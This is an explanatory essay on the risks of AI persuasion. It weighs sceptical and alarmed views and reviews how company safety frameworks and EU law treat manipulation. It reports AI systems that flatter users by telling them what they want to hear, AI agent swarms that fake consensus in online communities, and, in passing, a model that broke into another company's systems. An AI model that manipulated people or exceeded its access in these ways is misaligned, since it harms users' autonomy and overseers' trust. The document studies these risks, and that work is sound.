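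If an assistant pushes everyone the same way, differences between users change the size of the total effect but don't cancel it, so an average would eventually reveal the push. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a problem that averages could miss, in which companies train assistants on simple customer ratings and end up with systems that tell people what they want to hear. One user would become more firmly left-wing and another more firmly right-wing, while average opinion stayed the same.

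### The case for doubt

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues that people are much less gullible than popular accounts of propaganda suggest. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes a similar argument from evolution. Our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change what someone does. The essay adds that MKUltra, a secret American programme to develop mind control, had little success, and that decades of faked photographs have done less damage than one might have expected.

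Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study media and misinformation, similarly argue that fears about generative AI in elections are exaggerated because mass persuasion is difficult whatever tool a campaign uses. Cost estimates by Chen and colleagues support this. They conclude that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies, though they expect the risk to grow as more people use them.

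The evolutionary argument is convincing for short conversations with strangers, but less so for an assistant that has given someone good advice every day for a year, or a companion they have become attached to. People are right to trust sources that have been reliable, and a manipulator can exploit that trust. *Risks from AI persuasion* points out that friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, and that until now nobody could give millions of people that kind of personal attention. It compares the influence of such an AI to that of a charismatic, opinionated spouse whose opinions someone else controls.

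Sceptics also rely mostly on average effects and on topics where people have firm views. That evidence is appropriate for judging the risk to a general election, but it does not rule out serious harm to one user in 1,000 or the successful manipulation of a single official.

### The case for alarm

Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in early 2026 about swarms of AI agents that run many social media accounts, keep consistent identities and coordinate with one another. Such a swarm could join existing communities and make a fringe opinion look popular. This would avoid one of the limits that Chen and colleagues found, because the swarm would post where people are already reading and talking, without having to persuade anyone to start a conversation with a chatbot. The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment shows that AI can post in an existing community for months without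 causing alarm.

AI accounts that post unnoticed may still fail to change minds. A thousand of them may all reach the same few readers, who may forget what they saw or hear the opposite elsewhere. The threat seems greater in a small community where a swarm could account for much of the discussion, or on a new subject where people look to others to learn what is normal. It is still unclear how much false consensus created by AI shifts opinion in the long run.

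A second argument concerns power. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that the side with the strongest AI could win contests of persuasion, and *Risks from AI persuasion* extends this worry to competition between ideologies. Ideologies that spread aggressively tend to grow, but at present children and converts pick up only part of them. Very persuasive AI could remove that obstacle. People might then shield themselves and their children from rival ideologies, until society split into isolated groups or one group gained lasting control.

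A persuasive model alone is not enough for this argument to hold, because rivals with similar tools would cancel much of each other's influence. The argument is more convincing when one organisation also controls what people see, since an opponent can get good arguments from a free model but can't get an audience from it.

*Risks from AI persuasion* is itself cautious about the size of the threat. It estimates that persuasion as a separate problem is perhaps a tenth as serious as more standard failures to align AI with human goals. It also gives rough odds that certain systems would become technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods:

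| System | What it could do to at least half of people | Estimated chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly competent persuader | Become their most trusted source for the next few days, even after a warning that it may lie | 15% |
| Companion | Form an emotional bond over several months and influence opinions as much as a charismatic partner | 30% |
| Assistant | Become their preferred adviser and filter much of the information they receive | 30% |

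The essay calls these "very made-up numbers", but they still help show which scenarios it treats as greater concerns. It rates slow influence through a trusted assistant or companion as twice as likely as rapid persuasion of someone who is on guard.

Sceptics and alarmed researchers are often talking about different scenarios. Current evidence favours the sceptics when outsiders try to convert a population with brief messages. It is too thin to favour either side when the target is a powerful individual or someone who has used one assistant for years.

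### What safety frameworks and laws count

AI companies publish safety frameworks that say which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticise the company for rating its o1 model a "medium" risk mainly because people judged its messages persuasive, since such judgements rarely match how much messages change opinions.

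OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its written rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. The last one would clearly be hard to meet for slow influence on public opinion, but not for a suicide, which is impossible to remedy.

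Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained in the same coverage that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose, such as persuasion.

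OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework in September 2026, when it assessed the hacking abilities of a new model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). In August, the company had announced that it was rewriting the framework because the old document no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its stated reasons concerned cybersecurity and a model that had broken into another company's systems, not persuasion.

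OpenAI has meanwhile brought persuasion back in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, a category that includes influence operations, election interference and other organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. But OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For manipulation, it sets no levels of ability and calls its approach exploratory. It also argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

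Monitoring is useful for finding rare harms, since a company can search millions of conversations for cases that no experiment would be large enough to find. It can also expose groups of accounts that work together. It is less suited to detecting a slight lean in the assistant itself, because no single conversation would look suspicious. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk also includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A chatbot that contributed to 500 deaths in 500 unrelated conversations might not meet that threshold, because each death could count as a separate incident, although the definition is broad enough to include other severe harms.

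Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets a threshold for models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. This version, from April, is the latest the company lists on its website. The company describes the threshold as exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft for models that reach the threshold, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

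Expected harm means probability multiplied by severity, so in principle the threshold could cover both a small chance of disaster and a modest effect on everyone. The tests are narrower than the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model manipulated people more successfully than material made without generative AI, but no more successfully than earlier models. The model did not reach the level that would trigger a closer review.

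In the study behind these tests, Akbulut and colleagues counted how many people changed in certain ways. Someone who began on the opposite side counted as flipped if their rating crossed 50 on a 0 to 100 scale. A move from 49 to 51 therefore counted the same as a move from 5 to 95, while a move from 5 to 45 didn't count as a flip. The researchers compared the odds of flipping between groups. This comparison doesn't measure the average distance people moved or the most extreme reactions.

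The study split its 10,101 participants across three subjects and three conditions, or about 1,100 people in each combination. A reaction that affects one person in 1,000 would appear about once per combination, if at all. Akbulut and colleagues also couldn't ethically cause serious harm, so they used small choices, such as giving up part of a bonus, as a sign of larger risks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the abilities the company assesses, so OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion out of its main framework is not an industry standard.

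As Akbulut and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice both define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The code, which is voluntary and helps companies comply with the act, treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Article 5 of the act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses evidence about such risks but sets no thresholds for companies.

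The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities comes closest of these rules to protecting the few susceptible users, because it doesn't require the average user to be at risk. It may be hard to apply, since nobody can observe what would have happened to a particular person without the chatbot. If a chatbot doubled the rate of severe crises from one in 1,000 users to two in 1,000, and prevented none, it would have caused half of the crises among its users, but even a perfect experiment could not identify which ones.
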